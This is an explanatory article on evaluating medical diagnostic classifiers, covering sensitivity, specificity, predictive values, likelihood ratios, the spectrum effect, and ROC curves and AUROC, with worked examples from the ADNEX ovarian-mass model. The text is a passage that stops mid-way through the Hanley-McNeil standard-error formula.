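# Evaluating diagnostic classifiers: ROC analysis, performance measures and why they disagree

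## What do sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and accuracy measure?

A diagnostic classifier takes information about a patient, such as a blood result, a scan or a list of symptoms, and returns a number or a verdict on whether the patient has a particular disease. Examples include a blood sugar test for diabetes and a neural network used to detect atrial fibrillation in electrocardiograms. Researchers evaluate a classifier by applying it to patients whose true condition they establish by other means, then counting how often its results agree and disagree with that condition.

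There are many ways to reduce those counts to a single figure. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues review 32 performance measures and warn against 15 in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), later published in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). The simplest measures are sensitivity, specificity, the two predictive values and accuracy. All five are calculated from the same four counts but measure different things, so a classifier can do very well on one and badly on another.

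### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

Most classifiers produce a score before they give a diagnosis. The score rises as disease becomes more likely, but it isn't always a probability. For example, the risk of malignancy index, a 1990 formula for masses in or near the ovary, gives whole numbers from zero upwards, and doctors commonly use 200 as the cutoff, as Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues explain in *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (2020).

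Patients who score at or above the threshold test positive, and the rest test negative. Moving the threshold trades false negatives for false positives, or the reverse. *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* (Berrar, 2024) uses an example with ten cases, scored from 0.10 to 0.95, five of which can be treated as diseased and five as healthy. With the threshold just under 0.60, three of the five diseased cases test positive and four of the five healthy ones test negative. When the threshold drops to just under 0.25, all five diseased cases test positive, but only two of the healthy ones still test negative.

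Researchers check a classifier's verdicts against a reference standard, the procedure they accept as settling who has the disease. If a surgeon removes the tumour, the standard is usually histology, a pathologist's examination of the tissue. Patients who never have an operation have no tissue to examine, so researchers must use a less certain standard. Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues studied 4,905 women, many of whom had only follow-up scans. They counted a mass as benign if histology showed it to be (2,065 women), if it disappeared by itself (465), or if the ultrasound examiner judged it probably or certainly benign at every visit for about a year (911). Another 486 masses remained uncertain, and the team filled in those outcomes statistically. They concede that follow-up is probably less accurate than histology. Any mistake in the reference standard can make a correct verdict by the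 classifier look wrong or hide a real error.

The following pages use a data set from a test of ADNEX (Assessment of Different NEoplasias in the adneXa), a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian mass is malignant. The model uses the woman's age, the type of hospital, several ultrasound features and, in one version, the blood marker CA125. *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models* (Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 894 women awaiting surgery at six centres in four countries. The reference standard was histology, which is the firmer kind. Of the 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. That share, 49%, is the prevalence.

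Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reanalysed the same women with a threshold of 10%, a common recommendation for choosing between advanced and conservative surgery. (Where a threshold belongs depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of needless surgery.) Setting the verdicts against the histology gives a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
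|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) | 578 |
| Score below 10% | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

### Reading the table down and across

Each of the basic rates divides one or two of these cells by a total. They differ in which total.

| Measure | Calculation | ADNEX value | 95% interval |
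|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) = 414 / 434 | 0.954 | 0.934 to 0.974 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) = 296 / 460 | 0.643 | 0.603 to 0.686 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | TP / (TP + FP) = 414 / 578 | 0.716 | 0.679 to 0.753 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) = 296 / 316 | 0.937 | 0.911 to 0.964 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all = 710 / 894 | 0.794 | 0.768 to 0.819 |

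The intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the 894 women. Some measures in the table have a second name because fields use different terms. Sensitivity and positive predictive value, the terms used in medicine and epidemiology, are respectively called recall and precision in machine learning and information retrieval. Berrar points out that there is no mathematical difference.

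Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, among people with the same disease status. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result among people who have the disease, written P(positive | diseased), and specificity is P(negative | healthy). The predictive values are calculated across the rows, among people with the same test result, so PPV is P(diseased | positive) and NPV is P(healthy | negative).

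A woman whose ADNEX score is above 10% knows which row of the table she is in, but not which column, because she does not yet know whether she has cancer. Of the 578 women in her row, 414 (72%) had cancer. The sensitivity of 95% is easily mistaken for her probability of cancer. Of the 316 women with a score below 10%, 20 (about 6%) had a malignant tumour. In the 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues rate the predictive values as more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity, because the latter condition on an outcome that nobody knows at the time of the prediction.

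The columns are still useful. The row totals depend on how many diseased and healthy people entered the study, but the column rates, at least on paper, do not. Suppose the six centres had recruited ten times as many women with the same kind of benign tumours. The benign column would then hold 1,640 false positives and 2,960 true negatives. Sensitivity would still be 0.954 and specificity 0.643, but PPV would drop from 0.72 to 0.20, because the row of positive results would contain the same 414 cancers and ten times as many false positives. A PPV therefore applies to the population in which it was measured, and to get the PPV for another population, one has to recalculate it from sensitivity, specificity and the local prevalence.

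### Bayes' theorem and likelihood ratios

The rebuilding takes only a few steps. Write *p* for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A share *p* of patients have the disease, and a fraction Se of those test positive, so true positives make up Se × *p* of everyone tested. The healthy make up 1 − *p*, and a fraction 1 − Sp of them test positive by mistake, which adds (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*). PPV is the true positives as a share of all positives:

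PPV = Se × *p* / [Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)]

This is Bayes' theorem, the general rule for turning P(positive | diseased) into P(diseased | positive). The same steps for negative results give

NPV = Sp × (1 − *p*) / [Sp × (1 − *p*) + (1 − Se) × *p*]

In the ADNEX data, true positives make up 0.463 of all women and false positives 0.183, so the PPV is 0.463 / (0.463 + 0.183), or about 0.716, as in the table. If the prevalence were 20% and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would be 0.40 and the NPV 0.98.

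The theorem is easier to use in odds, where the odds of disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. Dividing the share of true positives by the share of false positives gives

odds after a positive result = odds before the test × Se / (1 − Sp)

The last factor, the positive likelihood ratio, compares how often diseased and healthy people test positive. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se) / Sp, makes the same comparison for negative results and multiplies the odds in the same way. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further a ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more informative the result is.

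For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, the positive likelihood ratio is 0.954 / 0.357, or about 2.7, and the negative likelihood ratio is 0.046 / 0.643, or about 0.07. The odds of malignancy before the test were 434 to 460, or 0.94. A positive result raises the odds to 2.5, a probability of 72%, and a negative result lowers them to 0.07, a probability of 6%. At this threshold, a negative result shifts the odds much more than a positive one, because it divides them by about 14 while a positive result multiplies them by about 2.7.

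Likelihood ratios also help identify tests that look strong only because their sensitivity or specificity is high. The 2021 primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Its positive likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.84, or 1.17, so a positive result raises a patient's probability of disease from 50% to only 54%. A negative result is more useful because it lowers the probability from 50% to 11%, but only 16% of healthy patients will get one.

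### One test at three prevalences

Holding everything else fixed shows most clearly how much prevalence can change a predictive value. Suppose 10,000 people take a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90.

| Prevalence | TP | FN | FP | TN | PPV | NPV | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
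| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 8,100 | 0.50 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8,910 | 0.083 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The positive likelihood ratio is 9 in every row, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9. At a prevalence of 50%, this turns even odds into odds of 9 to 1. At 1%, it raises the odds from 1 to 99 to only 1 to 11, so eleven of every twelve people who test positive are healthy. This happens even though only one healthy person in ten tests positive, because there are so many healthy people that a tenth of them far outnumber nine tenths of the sick.

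Differences this large occur between neighbouring clinics. In the 2020 ovarian study by Van Calster and colleagues, which covered 17 centres, 26% of women at specialist oncology centres had a mass that the team classed as malignant, compared with 10% at the other hospitals. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would have a PPV of 0.76 at a prevalence of 26% and 0.50 at a prevalence of 10%.

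Accuracy does not register any of this. It stands at 0.90 in all three rows, while the meaning of a positive result goes from near certainty to a one-in-twelve chance. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average of the two column rates, with prevalence as the weight:

accuracy = Se × *p* + Sp × (1 − *p*)

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, prevalence does not affect accuracy. When they differ, accuracy moves closer to sensitivity as prevalence rises and closer to specificity as it falls. In an appendix, Van Calster and colleagues plot a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.3. By the formula, its accuracy is 0.36 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.84 at 90%, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. An accuracy figure is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the prevalence.

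The last column of the table shows a worse problem. At a prevalence of 1%, a rule that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time, nine percentage points more often than the example test, yet it never finds a case. Replacing this rule with a classifier corrects the rule's errors on the true positives but introduces errors on the false positives. The classifier is therefore more accurate only when true positives outnumber false positives, that is, when its PPV is above one half. At a prevalence of 10%, the example test has 900 of each, so its accuracy equals the rule's. In the 894 women, ADNEX had an accuracy of 0.79, against 0.51 for calling every tumour benign, but it was this far ahead only because nearly half the women had cancer.

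The blanket rule's accuracy of 0.99 correctly reflects its error rate. In 10,000 people, it makes 100 errors and the test makes 1,000. But accuracy counts every error equally. The blanket rule's 100 errors are all missed cases of disease, while 990 of the test's 1,000 are false alarms. The problem also arises when the disease isn't rare. ADNEX missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms. If those numbers were swapped, its accuracy would still be 0.794, but few surgeons would call the two classifiers equally good. Class imbalance, meaning a prevalence far from one half, makes the flaw easier to see, and it has led researchers to substitutes such as F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient.

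### When sensitivity and specificity move too

So far, we have kept sensitivity and specificity fixed while changing prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes", and mentions only in passing that some features of a study or population can make them vary. The advice is sound as long as the kinds of people in each column stay the same. Sensitivity uses only the diseased column and specificity only the healthy one, so adding more people of the same kind to either column changes neither rate, apart from chance. But a hospital clinic with a high prevalence of some disease usually also sees more advanced cases than a family doctor does, and its healthy patients have often been sent there because something looked suspicious.

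The spectrum effect is variation in a test's performance that comes from the mix of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a simulation. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as fasting glucose, and anyone at 7 mmol/L or above has the disease. The test measures the trait with some error, so it will often misclassify a person whose true value is 7.1 but almost never one whose true value is 12. Misclassification is therefore concentrated among people close to the cut-off.

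If the whole population shifts towards lower glucose, prevalence falls. Sensitivity also falls, because most people who still have the disease are now just above the cut-off of 7, where a small error can change the result. Specificity rises because healthy people are now further from the cut-off. Over the prevalences that Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin simulated, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and likelihood ratios changed tenfold. Using likelihood ratios doesn't avoid the problem, because they are calculated from sensitivity and specificity.

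Their second simulation shows that prevalence itself does not drive the change. They gave the trait a distribution with two separate peaks, one for the healthy and one for the sick, with few people in between. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% at the same prevalence in the first simulation. A population like this can arise when researchers pick clear-cut patients from a hospital and healthy volunteers from the community. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either visibly pregnant or accompanying a pregnant friend. The test would look better there than among women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

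Real studies also show the effect, though not consistently. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests that examined whether sensitivity or specificity varied with the prevalence in each study. About one meta-analysis in three showed a statistically significant link. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose. Between a screening programme at 5% prevalence and a specialist clinic at 45%, that adds up to a fall of 4 to 20 points. The other two thirds of the meta-analyses are limited evidence of stability, because a meta-analysis of a modest number of studies can easily miss a slope of that size.

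Patient characteristics can affect a test's performance even more than the setting does. In a study by Moons and colleagues of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, the positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in people with a systolic blood pressure above 140 mm Hg and 17.0 in people with a lower one. If a patient has a 20% chance of disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 49% with the first ratio and to 81% with the second.

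An invented case from the same article shows how this affects the Bayes calculation. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The PPV within that study was about 96%. The doctor applies Bayes' theorem with his own prevalence of 10% and gets a PPV of 78%. But a second report tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a PPV of 50% at the same prevalence. Correcting for prevalence therefore removed less than half of the exaggeration. The rest came from the choice of patients in the first study, and no formula that takes that study's sensitivity and specificity as given can remove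 it.

ADNEX's sensitivity also appears to depend on the type and stage of tumour. A 2025 review, *Preoperative Risk Stratification of Adnexal Masses*, reports that several validation studies found lower sensitivity for borderline and early-stage tumours, which can look like benign masses on ultrasound. A hospital that sees mostly advanced cancers will therefore measure a higher sensitivity than one that sees mostly early ones.

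The mix of women in the healthy column can also change. The 894 women in the table were all awaiting surgery, so a doctor had already judged each mass worth removing. The 2020 study by Van Calster and colleagues also included women whose doctors chose to watch and wait, most of whom probably had masses that looked plainly benign on the scan. About 20% of its 4,905 women had a malignant tumour. At the same 10% threshold, ADNEX with CA125 had a sensitivity of 91% (95% interval 85% to 95%) and a specificity of 85% (81% to 89%). The sensitivity is compatible with the 95% found in the surgical patients, but the specificity is too high to be compatible with their 64%. The first simulation predicts a difference in this direction.

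The comparison is rough because the 2020 figures are averages across centres, the hospitals were not the same, and the reference standard was partly follow-up. Even so, the practical difference is large. At a prevalence of 20%, the surgical patients' sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 0.40, whereas those from the broader group give about 0.60.

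## How is a ROC curve built, and what does the area under it mean?

ADNEX had slightly higher sensitivity but much lower specificity among the women awaiting surgery than in the broader 2020 group. These differences don't show in which group the model better separates malignant from benign masses. A higher threshold for the surgical patients would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity in that group, and both might then have matched the values in the broader group.

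*Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006) describes the same difficulty with two equally skilled radiologists who read mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest suspicion and the other waits for clearer signs, so the first finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for a biopsy. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem by plotting every pair of sensitivity and false positive rate that a classifier can reach as its threshold moves. The two radiologists' operating points lie on the same curve and differ only in the threshold each radiologist uses.

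### From radar to machine learning

The ROC curve's name comes from radio engineering, where someone has to decide whether the fluctuating voltage in a receiver is noise alone or noise with a signal in it. Many accounts date the curve to the Second World War, including *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays*, which mentions radar operators trying to tell enemy aircraft from flocks of birds. The psychologist John Swets dates it later. His *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (1986) traces the graph to *The theory of signal detectability* by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), and names Birdsall as its inventor. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, according to Acoustics Today (2021). Swets learned the method from Birdsall, so his is probably the better account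 of the graph's origin, even if the problem behind it dates from the war.

Tanner and Swets brought the theory into psychology in 1954. Lusted later introduced it to radiology. *Interrelationships* dates this to 1960, while *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task* dates it to 1971. McNeil, Weber and Harrison (1977), in *Use of signal detection theory in examining the results*, applied it to contrast X-ray images of the lymph system in patients with Hodgkin's disease. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, proposed using the area to evaluate machine learning algorithms, which is now routine.

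### Drawing the curve for ten patients

Suppose a classifier scores ten patients. Four have the disease, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Six are healthy, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The threshold starts above 0.9, where nobody tests positive, and moves down past one patient's score at a time.

| Threshold | Patient added to the positives | TP | FP | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
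|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | diseased | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | diseased | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | healthy | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | diseased | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | healthy | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | healthy | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | diseased | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | healthy | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | healthy | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
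| 0.1 | healthy | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, with the points joined in order. Each of the four diseased patients moves the line up by a quarter, and each of the six healthy patients moves it right by a sixth. The result is a staircase from the bottom left corner, where everyone tests negative, to the top right, where everyone tests positive. A perfect classifier would rank all the diseased patients first, so its line would run straight up the left side and then along the top.

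The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the total area of the six strips under the staircase, each one-sixth wide. Their heights are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.833.

### The area as a share of pairs

Comparing patients in pairs also gives 0.833. Pairing each of the four diseased patients with each of the six healthy ones makes 24 pairs. The diseased patients at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all six healthy patients, the one at 0.6 outscores five, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The diseased patient therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, a proportion of 0.833.

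The match is no accident. Four upward steps and six rightward steps cut the square into a grid of 24 equal cells, with one row for each diseased patient and one column for each healthy patient. A cell lies under the curve exactly when the falling threshold reaches its diseased patient before its healthy one, so the area counts the correctly ordered pairs. For scores on a continuous scale, the same argument takes one line of calculus. If *f*(*t*) is the density of healthy patients' scores at *t*, then

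AUROC = ∫ P(diseased score > *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* = P(diseased score > healthy score)

where one patient of each kind is drawn at random. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this reading to radiologists and stressed that the proof needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. They credit the result to Green and Swets, who worked on experiments in which an observer gets two stimuli and has to say which one contains the signal. The AUROC is the share of such trials that the observer would get right.

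Statisticians already had a name for the pair count. The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. To run it on the ten patients, rank the scores from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest. The diseased patients have ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, which sum to 30. The lowest sum that four patients could have is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and each healthy person whom a diseased patient outranks adds one to it. The excess is therefore 20, the number of correct pairs. In general, with *R* for the diseased patients' rank sum and *n*₁ and *n*₀ for the numbers of diseased and healthy patients,

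AUROC = [*R* − *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1)/2] / (*n*₁ × *n*₀)

Hanley and McNeil, who credit Bamber with spotting the link, used it to derive a standard error for the area.

An AUROC of 0.833 means that if we pair a random ill patient with a random healthy one, the classifier has about an 83% chance of scoring the ill patient higher. It does not mean that the classifier is right about 83% of patients, and it doesn't tell a doctor how likely a single patient's result is to be correct. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) describes a published abstract that treated the area as a direct measure of sensitivity or specificity.

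### Ties and coarse ratings

If a diseased and a healthy patient have the same score, the pair counts as one half. Suppose the healthy patient at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, the same as a diseased patient. Both would then be classified as positive at the same threshold, so the curve would rise diagonally across their cell and cut it in half. The count would be 20.5 out of 24 pairs, or 0.854, which equals the area under the curve.

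Ties matter more when people assign the scores. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from Hanley and McNeil's counts.

| Rating | Abnormal (51) | Normal (58) | Sensitivity if positives start here | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of this rating |
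|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 33 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 18.8 |
| Probably abnormal | 11 | 11 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| Questionable | 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Probably normal | 2 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Definitely normal | 3 | 33 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

There are 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 correctly and tied 310. Counting each tie as half correct gives an area of (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893. Counting every tie as an error would give 0.84, and counting every tie as a success would give 0.95, so the convention for ties is worth checking when a scale has only a few steps. Joining the five points with straight lines tends to give a slightly smaller area than a smooth curve would. The smooth curve that Hanley and McNeil report for the same data has an area of 0.911.

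### The diagonal and the slope

A classifier that scores patients at random gives the diseased and the healthy the same chance of testing positive at any threshold. Its sensitivity therefore equals its false positive rate, apart from random variation, so its curve follows the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. A curve well below the diagonal is still informative, because reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.2 into one of 0.8. White and colleagues found an abstract in which even the upper confidence limit for the AUROC was under 0.5, possibly because someone had mislabelled the diseased and healthy groups.

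The slope of the curve at any point measures how strongly the corresponding score indicates disease. When the threshold drops slightly past a score *t*, sensitivity rises by the share of diseased patients who score about *t*, and the false positive rate rises by the share of healthy patients who do. The slope is the first share divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio for a score of exactly *t*.

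The positive likelihood ratio from the previous section differs from this because it groups together everyone above the threshold. It is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the operating point. For ADNEX at 10%, that point is (0.357, 0.954) and the slope is 2.7. The negative likelihood ratio is the slope of the line from the operating point to the top right corner, here 0.07.

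The two kinds of ratio differ widely in the CT data. If "probably abnormal" and "definitely abnormal" both count as positive, the positive likelihood ratio is 0.86 / 0.22, or about 3.9. But the reader rated 11 abnormal and 11 normal cases "probably abnormal", and that rating multiplies the odds of disease by only 1.14. The ratio of 3.9 is high almost entirely because of the patients in the top category. A doctor who replaces the actual score with "positive" loses this difference.

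On what Metz calls a "proper" curve, the slope falls steadily from left to right, so a higher score always means stronger evidence of disease. In small samples the slope varies erratically. The ten-patient staircase alternates between vertical and flat, so its steps don't give reliable likelihood ratios.

### Average sensitivity

Metz interprets the area another way, as the average height of the curve, which is the sensitivity averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Adding up the six strips gave this average for the ten patients. The same area is also the average specificity over all sensitivities. The specificities for the four diseased patients are 1, 1, 0.83 and 0.5, which also average 0.833.

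The strips show how much each range of false positive rates contributes to the area, which the pair count does not. In the example, the strips to the right of a false positive rate of 0.5 contribute 0.5 of the total 0.833, or three fifths of the area, even though a clinic is unlikely to use a test that raises a false alarm for more than half of its healthy patients. Two classifiers can therefore have the same AUROC but perform differently at the false positive rates a clinic would accept, which is why partial areas are used.

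### What leaves the curve unchanged

Since sensitivity uses only diseased patients and the false positive rate only healthy ones, neither axis depends on how many there are of each. Copy every healthy patient in the example ten times, so that prevalence drops from 40% to about 6%. Each rightward step becomes ten steps a tenth as long, the curve stays where it was, and the classifier now ranks 200 of 240 pairs correctly. At a threshold of 0.6, though, there are now ten false positives instead of one, and the PPV falls from 0.75 to 0.23. (A precision-recall curve plots this quantity, so it does change with prevalence.)

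The copies must be of the same kind of patient. Metz points out that the height of the curve depends on the mix of cases, such as how many of the cancers are early ones, so the spectrum effect applies to the AUROC as well as to sensitivity and specificity. A radiologist who expects few cancers may demand stronger signs before calling a scan positive. If nothing else changes, this moves the operating point along the curve without changing the curve itself.

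The curve also does not depend on the units of the score. As the threshold falls, it reaches patients in order from the highest score to the lowest, so any change to the scores that preserves this order leaves the curve unchanged. Squaring the ten scores, dividing them by ten or taking their logarithms would not change the curve. Researchers can therefore draw the risk of malignancy index, which is not a probability, on the same graph as ADNEX.

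### The binormal model

Radiologists who rate scans on a five-point scale produce only four points between the corners, so researchers often fit a smooth curve. The usual choice is the binormal model, in which the scores of healthy patients follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and those of diseased patients follow another with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Draw one patient from each group and subtract the healthy score from the diseased one. The difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₀² + σ₁². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

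AUROC = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)]

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If the two standard deviations are equal, the AUROC depends only on the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists call this distance *d*′ ("d-prime"), and the formula simplifies to Φ(*d*′/√2). A *d*′ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a *d*′ of 2 gives 0.92.

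An example in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows why the theory caught on. Two people study a set of faces and later have to pick them out from new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. Under the equal-variance model, both have a *d*′ of about 2, so they sit on the same ROC curve and differ only in how readily they say "old". The second person's memory looks worse if we compare accuracy averaged over old and new faces, which is 84% for the first person and 74% for the second.

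The same conversion gives rough estimates for ADNEX. Its sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 85% in the 2020 study correspond to a *d*′ of about 2.4 and an AUROC of 0.95. In the surgical patients, 95% and 64% correspond to about 2.1 and 0.93. On these estimates, the model separated the tumours slightly less well among women awaiting surgery, but most of the 21-point gap in specificity came from operating at a different point on a similar curve. An estimate from one operating point depends heavily on the assumption of equal spread, and a curve measured at many thresholds could easily give a different figure.

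Equal spread is the weak part of the model. In a companion article, Swets compared the shapes of measured ROC curves. Relabelling each axis in standard normal units turns a binormal curve into a straight line with slope σ₀/σ₁, which is 1 if the spreads are equal. The measured curves were close to straight, but their slopes varied. Describing a curve therefore takes two numbers, so a single AUROC leaves out information about its shape.

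The raw scores need not be normal, because order-preserving changes to them leave the curve unchanged. As Metz explains, it is enough that some such change, which nobody has to identify, would make both distributions roughly normal. With small samples or few rating categories, though, the model sometimes produces curves with impossible-looking shapes. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, found that readers' confidence scores in a study of CT scans of the colon were far from normal. If most ratings pile up at the two ends of the scale, there are few points in between, and the shape of the fitted curve there comes largely from the model's assumptions. Hanley and McNeil expected that fitting would seldom be necessary for statistical models that, like ADNEX, give nearly every patient a different score.

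### What the curve leaves out

The properties that make ROC curves easy to compare also remove information a doctor needs. The graph doesn't show thresholds unless someone labels the points with them. A reader can see that a sensitivity of 0.75 comes with a false positive rate of 0.17, but not that this requires a cutoff of 0.6. The graph also omits predictive values, which a reader who knows the prevalence can calculate for any point on the curve, but not from the AUROC alone.

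The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The ten scores in the example sum to 4.65 when read as probabilities, so the classifier predicts between four and five cases where there are four. Dividing every score by ten reduces the prediction to about half a case but leaves the AUROC at 0.833. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 50% or more would treat five of the ten patients based on the original scores and none based on the reduced ones.

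### Is 0.8 good?

Because the area has no units that mean much to a clinician, authors often describe it in words, but they use different words for the same values. White and colleagues quote one scheme in which 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable" and 0.8 to 0.9 is "excellent", and another in which the same ranges are "fair" and "good". *Best serum biomarker combination for ovarian cancer classification* uses "excellent" for everything from 0.7 to 0.9, and *Identifying the Oxidative Stress-related Hub Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy by Bioinformatics Analysis* uses "outstanding" for 0.8 to 0.9.

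The table uses the binormal model to show what the boundaries mean in practice, assuming equal spread in the two groups and a threshold at which 10% of healthy patients test positive.

| AUROC | Distance between means (*d*′) | Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 10% | PPV at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

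A classifier whose AUC is just high enough to be called "excellent" under the first scheme would miss more than half of the diseased patients at this threshold. It could be useless for ruling out cancer but adequate for choosing whom to invite first for a scan. Performance also doesn't jump at the boundaries between labels. Raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.81 increases sensitivity from about 0.44 to 0.48, which is similar to the gain from any other step of 0.02 nearby.

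What counts as a large AUROC also depends on the question. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* uses the AUROC to measure how much hospitals differ in deaths after a heart attack, and its proposed scale treats 0.66 to 0.72 as a large difference. According to the paper, these values rest on the authors' own experience, and other outcomes may need other standards.

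The labels seem to have done some harm. White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUROC values, including confidence limits, from the abstracts of nearly 97,000 papers in PubMed. They expected honestly reported estimates to form a smooth distribution, and they excluded values with one decimal place so that rounding would not create false peaks. They found too many estimates just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. They suspect that some researchers re-analyse their data until the AUROC passes one of these thresholds, or report only the best of several models.

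Journals' preference for impressive results could produce a similar pattern without any such behaviour, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a similar excess above 0.8 appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty. The method can't identify which papers are affected, but it gives readers reason to be more suspicious of a reported 0.81 than of a 0.78. White and colleagues say the labels have "no scientific basis" and cite an earlier review of 58 papers that recommended reporting the AUROC without them.

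## How precisely can a ROC curve be estimated?

An AUROC of 0.81 in one sample of patients might have been 0.78 in another sample from the same clinic. This variation depends more on the size of the rarer class, which in most studies is the diseased patients, than on the total number of patients. Each diseased patient adds one upward step to the ROC curve, which raises sensitivity by 0.2 percentage points if there are 500 diseased patients and by 5 points if there are 20. The 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 0.80 is about 0.76 to 0.84 with 500 diseased patients and 0.62 to 0.98 with 20.

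Counting pairs hides this problem. Twenty diseased and 980 healthy patients form 19,600 pairs, but each diseased patient appears in 980 of them. If one diseased patient happens to have a very low score, nearly all 980 of that patient's pairs are ranked incorrectly.

### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil allow for the shared patients in their formula for the standard error, which measures how much the AUROC typically varies from sample to sample. Write θ for the AUROC, *n*₁ for the number of diseased patients and *n*₀ for the number of healthy ones. Then

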